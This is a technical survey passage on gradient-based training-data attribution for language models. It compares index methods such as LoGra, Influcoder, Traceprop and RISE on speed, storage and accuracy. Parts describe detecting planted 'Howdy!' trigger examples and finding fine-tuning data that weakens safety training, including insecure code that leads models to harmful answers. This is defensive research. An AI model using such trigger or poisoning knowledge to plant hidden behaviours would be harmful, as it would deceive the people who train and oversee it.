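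AirRep averaged 0.262 over the four collections, compared with 0.185 for LoGra, and its vector was 48 times smaller. Much of the difference comes from giving more weight to examples with strong scores instead of adding up all the scores equally. An encoder trained without this weighting averaged 0.198, only slightly above LoGra. That smaller lead is probably the better guide for someone who wants to rank individual documents.

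AirRep processes examples about 80 times faster than LoGra, but it has to be trained first. Retraining it from scratch for a new task saves time overall only after about 475,000 examples, at 5.6 GPU-hours. That calculation uses a version of AirRep trained on less data, which only matches LoGra with 1,152 numbers per example.

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, train an encoder to imitate gradients directly:

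1. Compute the gradients of small adapter matrices for 3,000 training examples and 1,500 queries, and project each to 65,536 numbers with a sparse transform.
2. Compute the cosine of every training example with every query. The 4,500 gradients give 4.5 million target scores.
3. Train the encoder so that the cosines of its vectors match these targets. One part of the loss rewards correlation over a whole batch, and the other rewards getting each query's strongest matches right.

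With Qwen3-4B as the target model, a 68-million-parameter encoder was 35 times faster than LoGra. It was also 18 times faster than LoGra run on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and its ranking agreed better with the target's gradients. Including set-up time, the encoder was faster than LoGra on the smaller model after 25,000 examples. However, the accuracy measure was lenient because it averaged each training example's influence over all 800 queries before comparing rankings. It therefore didn't test whether the encoder finds the right examples for any particular query.

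Two further tests, both with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, did check retrieval. The first was to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of about 10,000, and the score was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The second was to find examples stating a given fact among 5,473 candidates.

| Method | Toxic examples, two pools | Facts, recall in top 50 | Facts, MRR | Time for facts |
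|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.349 | 0.583 | – |
| Encoder before this training | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.279 | 0.753 | 8 s |
| Influcoder | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.460 | 0.830 | 7 s, plus 462 s set-up |
| Gradient cosine | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.493 | 0.836 | 889 s |
| LESS | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.499 | 0.767 | 2,607 s |

Training on gradient cosines improved the encoder in every column and brought it close to the gradient methods, but in both tests the encoder was trained on the same kind of data as the pool. An encoder trained on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, had a rank correlation of 0.60 with gradient influence on other Dolly examples but only 0.06 on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. A correlation that low would make it almost useless for filtering pretraining data.

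Within a familiar collection, such an encoder would suit approximate search much better than gradients do. Kachler and colleagues' smallest encoder produces 512 numbers per example, or 2 kB at four bytes each. All 365 million C4 passages would take about 750 GB, roughly the size of the index of 11 billion compressed text embeddings, and quantization could reduce that. Kachler and colleagues leave combining the encoder with approximate search to future work and have not tested whether an existing encoder can be adapted quickly to a new collection.

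## Stored gradients compared with recomputed gradients

A gradient index scores every query against the same stored vectors, all of which contain compression error. The alternative is to recompute the full training gradients for each batch of queries and store only the scores. These scores have no projection or rounding error, and they take up only about 2 GB for 256 queries against two million passages.

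Storing full gradients takes up disk space, and reading them back can be slower than recomputing them. Reading a 16 GB gradient at 5 GB per second takes 3.2 seconds, while an A100 GPU can recompute it for a 512-token passage in less than half a second. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* rejects disk storage for this reason.

### Sharing one scan among many queries

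One scan of the training data can serve many queries if all the query gradients fit in memory, but only a handful fit at full size. Grosse and colleagues therefore multiply each query gradient by the inverse EK-FAC curvature matrix, then approximate the result for each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices of rank 32.

Before EK-FAC is applied, the rank of a query gradient is at most the number of tokens in the query. EK-FAC removes that limit because it divides the gradient entry by entry in its own coordinate system, much as Adam's scaling does in the original coordinates. In practice, a few components still dominate the result. On a 52-billion-parameter model, rank-32 factors gave almost the same scores as full query gradients, and hundreds of queries fit in memory.

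In Llama-3-8B, a feed-forward matrix has 4,096 by 14,336 entries, or 58.7 million, and its rank-32 factors have 0.59 million. If attribution covers only the feed-forward layers, as in the work of Grosse and colleagues, storing the factors for 256 queries takes 29 GB instead of 2.9 TB. Each query adds about 0.35 per cent to the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes, so 256 queries nearly double it.

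Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a small part of a pretraining corpus. They had estimated that for most queries, the top ten from 5 million random sequences would be at least as influential as the top ten from a word filter. But the highest scores followed a power law, with a few sequences far above the rest, so a random sample can easily miss the most influential ones.

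### LoGra's measurements

Choe and colleagues measured both approaches with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. On one A100, LoGra computed and saved projected gradients at 4,696 tokens per second. The indexing pass therefore takes

$$\frac{10^9}{4{,}696 \times 3{,}600} \approx 59 \text{ GPU hours}$$

and the index fills 3.5 TB. LoGra then scored 79,004 pairs of a query and a passage per second. With 512-token passages, 256 queries make 500 million pairs, which take 1.8 hours.

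EK-FAC recomputed the training gradients and scored 12.2 pairs per second. From that rate, Choe and colleagues estimated that 256 queries would take 11,300 GPU hours. LoGra needs 61 hours for the same queries, including the indexing pass.

Most of this gap comes from query batch size. EK-FAC handled four queries at a time, so 256 queries required 64 scans of about 178 hours each. With rank-32 factors, a single scan could serve all 256 queries and would take roughly 110 hours at LoGra's speed or 230 at EK-FAC's, allowing for the extra arithmetic. LoGra would then be two to four times faster instead of 186 times. The 6,500-fold throughput gain that Choe and colleagues report also compares batches of 256 queries with batches of four.

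Querying an index also takes time. LoGra took 1.4 hours to score four queries and only 1.8 hours to score 256, because it spent most of the time reading the 3.5 TB index. Faster disks would shorten the wait, but a single query would still take nearly as long as a large batch.

### When an index pays for itself

Suppose that building the index takes $I$ hours, scoring a batch of queries against it takes $S$ hours, and a scan that recomputes the gradients takes $R$ hours. The index saves time overall once the number of batches $n$ satisfies

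$$I + nS < nR, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{I}{R-S} .$$

| Recomputation method | Queries per batch | R | S | Break-even, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC as measured | 4 | 178 h | 1.4 h | 0.3 |
| Rank-32 factors, estimated | 256 | 110–230 h | 1.8 h | 0.3–0.5 |
| As fast as the indexing pass | 1–4 | 60 h | 1.4 h | 1.0 |

A break-even point below 1 means that the index is already faster for the first batch. Both approaches must compute every training gradient at least once, so the break-even point is never much above one batch. The choice depends on how often new questions arrive rather than on their total number. For 200 questions all known today, recomputation may be worth two to four times the computing time because it avoids compression error. If those questions arrived over a year instead, recomputation would take up to 200 scans.

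The calculation assumes the model stays the same and compressed scores are good enough. In the GPT-2 tests, LoGra's linear datamodeling score was between 35 and 79 per cent of EK-FAC's, depending on index size. The calculation also leaves out fitting EK-FAC, which takes about 8 GPU hours per 10 million tokens at the measured speeds but is done only once per model.

Disk space also adds to the cost of storing gradients. Choe and colleagues give 2024 Amazon prices of about $4 per hour for an A100 and $0.03 per hour for a terabyte of storage. At those prices, the indexing pass costs $237 and storage costs $77 a month, so storage costs as much as the pass after 94 days. If nobody will use an index for longer than that, it would be cheaper to delete it and rebuild it later. This period is the same for any size of data set, but unlike the break-even points in hours, it depends on prices. If the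 price of GPU time halved and the price of storage stayed the same, the period would be 47 days.

A program can also combine the two approaches by using the index to pick 10,000 candidates and then recomputing full gradients for only those. The recomputation takes about an hour at EK-FAC's measured speed.

### Collecting gradients during training

Training already computes most of what an indexing pass needs. Traceprop, the system Nautiyal built, saves a compressed version of it during fine-tuning with small adapter matrices:

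1. In each adapter layer, a two-sided projection with sparse random matrices $P_i$ and $P_o$ reduces a passage's gradient to an 8-by-8 matrix $M$.
2. The program adds the projected activations and output gradients to two running covariance matrices, $A = \sum (P_i a_t)(P_i a_t)^\top$ and $D = \sum (P_o \delta_t)(P_o \delta_t)^\top$.
3. When a query arrives, each stored matrix becomes $(D+\lambda_o I)^{-1/2} M (A+\lambda_i I)^{-1/2}$. Dot products between these matrices are influence scores with a Kronecker-product curvature.

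Gradients and curvature need no separate pass. Tracking 34 layers of Pythia-1B produced 2,176 numbers per example and added 2.6 per cent to training time, compared with 10.7 per cent for the fastest version of LogIX. On Pythia-6.9B, the overheads were 11.3 and 27.0 per cent. Nautiyal could not explain why the overhead grew. The Pythia-1B runs were short, with 200 steps of eight examples. For comparison, a separate pass after three epochs of fine-tuning would add about a third to the total time.

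On a small transformer, Traceprop's datamodeling score was 0.641 and LogIX's best was 0.639, a difference well within the uncertainty. Both scores used gradients from the finished model, so the comparison supports the projection and the curvature estimate but doesn't test gradients collected during training.

Gradients stored during training depend on the model's weights at each step, so identical passages produce different gradients if one comes early and the other late. In the standard adapter design, one of the two matrices starts at zero, which makes the other's gradient exactly zero on the first step. Nautiyal compared stored and recomputed gradients in a single GPT-2 run with 1,000 training sentences. With TRAK's formula, gradients collected during training scored 0.174 and gradients from the finished model scored 0.097, with uncertainties of 0.05 to 0.07. Collecting early did no visible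 harm in that run, but pretraining starts from random weights, where early gradients may be much less informative about the final model.

Only those who train the model can use this method. Quirke and colleagues include a similar one in Bergson, EleutherAI's attribution library, and estimate that it adds 17 per cent to training time.

### Sketching only the output layer

Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, avoid the backward pass altogether. Their method, RISE, uses only the output layer, which turns the final hidden vector $h_t$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If $p_t$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the correct token and zeros elsewhere, the layer's gradient is

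$$\sum_t r_t h_t^\top, \qquad r_t = p_t - e_{y_t} .$$

A forward pass supplies both vectors. RISE keeps only the most probable tokens and the correct one. In one test, keeping 128 tokens plus the correct one preserved 99.6 per cent of the squared length of $r_t$.

The vector $r_t$ does not reflect the similarity between "cat" and "kitten", so RISE also computes $g_t = W^\top r_t$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix. $g_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_t$, and words with similar weights in $W$ give similar vectors. The sum of $g_t h_t^\top$ over $t$ is the gradient of an extra linear layer inserted just before the output layer and initialized to the identity. RISE compresses $r_t$, $g_t$ and $h_t$ with sparse transforms, scales each to length 1, and stores two sums of outer products, one of $r_t$ with $h_t$ and one of $g_t$ with $h_t$.

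The scaling changes what the score measures. Since $r_t$ equals $1-p$ times a vector of roughly constant length, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, scaling removes the $1-p$ factor almost exactly. That factor made the usual loss perform badly in the tests by Yu and colleagues, so removing it may explain part of RISE's success at retrieval. But if the model is so confident that RISE keeps only the correct token, $r_t$ becomes zero and the token contributes nothing.

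Ran and colleagues hid examples with the trigger word "Howdy!" in a pool of 5,000. The accuracy column gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each method's 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked examples. This is an easier test than ranking the whole pool.

| Model | Method | Index | Build time | Time per query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | RISE | 61 MB | 44 s | 0.018 s | 0.939 |
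| Pythia-1B | TrackStar | 163 MB | 116 s | 0.59 s | 0.814 |
| Pythia-1B | RapidIn | 1.6 GB | 27 min | 8.0 s | 0.115 |
| OLMo-3-32B | RISE | 42 MB | 4.6 min | 0.080 s | 0.973 |
| OLMo-3-32B | TrackStar | 1.1 GB | 11 min | 3.7 s | 0.783 |

Averaged over three tasks on Pythia-6.9B, RISE scored 0.912, RapidIn 0.737 and TrackStar 0.732. RISE ranked first only on the trigger-word task. TrackStar was slightly better than RISE at separating financial from medical text, but it scored only 0.476 at separating good text from junk. RapidIn was slightly better than RISE on the junk task, but it scored only 0.475 on the trigger-word task. RapidIn also ran out of memory on the larger model.

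Retrieval was much harder in larger pools. After Ran and colleagues added a million web pages, only 5.9 per cent of RISE's top ten results contained the trigger "howdy!", compared with 3.0 per cent for BM25. A plain text search for the trigger would have found every correct result, because they defined a correct result as one that contained it. The test used a small version of the index, with 352 numbers per example, and a model that had not trained on the planted examples.

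In a more practical test, RISE selected 5,000 texts from a pool of 50,000 that was 90 per cent junk. Good texts made up 87.6 per cent of its selection and 65.1 per cent of TrackStar's. A model trained on RISE's selection scored higher on a word-counting benchmark (4.1 per cent against 2.5 per cent), but no higher on science questions. None of these tests measures how well RISE predicts the effect of removing an example.

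Ran and colleagues justify using only the output layer by its large gradients. In the 32-billion-parameter model, its squared gradient was 27.8 times that of an average transformer layer. But large gradients needn't mean large influence. If a layer's gradients all grow tenfold, its curvature grows a hundredfold, and its influence scores stay the same as long as damping grows in proportion to the curvature. Grosse and colleagues, who set damping this way, found that influence was spread evenly over the feed-forward layers on average. The middle layers captured more abstract similarities, while the top and bottom layers captured similarities closer to the wording. An index of the output layer may therefore miss influential texts that share an idea with the query but not its wording.

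### Filtering fine-tuning data with a stored index

Saving gradients from only part of the model can be enough for selecting data. Reddy and colleagues used the simplified version of LoRIF described earlier to find examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, that weaken a model's safety training. If their index covers all seven linear layers in each of the last four blocks, it holds 1,792 numbers per example, or 6.7 GB in total. At the speed of the one-hour indexing pass, processing the 43,469 unsafe answers used as queries would take about three minutes, so checking the same collection for another kind of behaviour would be quick.

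Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on a case with a known cause. Training on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar secure ones with the gradients of these harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure program outscored a secure one 86.5 per cent of the time with a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent with a Qwen model. Before the models were trained on insecure code, the figures were 43.1 and 55.2 per cent, close to chance. However, the fine-tuned models had seen only the insecure programs, so familiarity could explain part of the difference. A model trained on the secure programs would be a useful control.

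The second check was to retrain without the highest-scoring fifth of Tulu 3. The table gives the success rate of an automated attack, averaged over three runs. The "judge" is a language model that removed the fifth of the examples it rated least safe.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | Earlier gradient method | Simplified LoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
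| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

This is good evidence that the scores identify a harmful group of examples, and the models kept most of their other abilities. Removing more data didn't always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate was 33.7 per cent after removing a tenth of the data, 30.3 per cent after removing a fifth and 39.0 per cent after removing two-fifths.

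It is less clear which of the removed examples caused the damage. The filter removed simple arithmetic stories and failed attempts to run code unusually often, but Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. The filter also removed about 40 per cent of two subsets made for safety training, including some refusals, perhaps because they discuss the same topics as the unsafe answers. The judge removed similar shares of those subsets without the same benefit, so their removal alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

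All the scores came from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and helped models from three families, but such transfer isn't guaranteed. In the insecure-code test, comparing the Qwen model's gradients with harmful answers written by the Mistral model lowered the figure from 60.4 to 24.7 per cent, so the secure programs usually scored higher.

### Keeping an index up to date

Further training makes an index out of date, and the effect can be large. In the insecure-code test, the same programs and harmful answers gave 43.1 per cent before fine-tuning and 86.5 per cent after it. Indexing LoGra's billion tokens again takes another 59 GPU hours for each new version of the model, and another 3.5 TB if the old index has to remain available.

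Adding data is easier if the model stays the same, for example when a developer screens new texts before training on them. The program computes gradients for the new texts with the same projection and appends them. It also updates the projected curvature matrix. If $N$ examples gave $\tilde H$ and $m$ new ones arrive, the new matrix is

$$\tilde H_{\text{new}} = \frac{N\tilde H + \sum_{\text{new}} \tilde g_i \tilde g_i^\top}{N+m} .$$

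To delete an example, the program removes its vector and subtracts its term from the sum. Neither change requires recomputing old gradients if the index stores them before the curvature correction. If the index stores corrected vectors at full precision, the program has to correct them again. An index that stores only signs, like that of Heo and colleagues, needs new gradients for an exact update because signs omit the coordinates' magnitudes. Gradients from new kinds of text may also lie outside the directions that a fitted projection keeps.

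Deleting a vector doesn't remove the text's effect on the model. Only retraining or an unlearning method can do that. Without either, the remaining scores still describe a model trained on the deleted text.

Bergson supports both storing and recomputing gradients. According to its *Gradient Collection* page, the `build` command writes each batch of gradients to disk, while `score` compares each batch with query gradients prepared in advance and then discards the batch. Quirke and colleagues recommend a stored index when there are many queries. For the most accurate results, they recommend methods that follow the whole training run, but these need checkpoints saved during training, which developers of open models often don't publish. On one machine with eight A100s, Bergson could compute dot products for models of up to 72 billion parameters and EK-FAC scores for models of up to 14 billion.

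The library can split a search index into several parts to save memory, but Quirke and colleagues describe no command for adding or deleting examples in an existing gradient store. A user can build a second store for new examples with the same model, projection and curvature matrix, search both stores and merge the results by score. The user can also leave deleted examples out of the results until the next rebuild.
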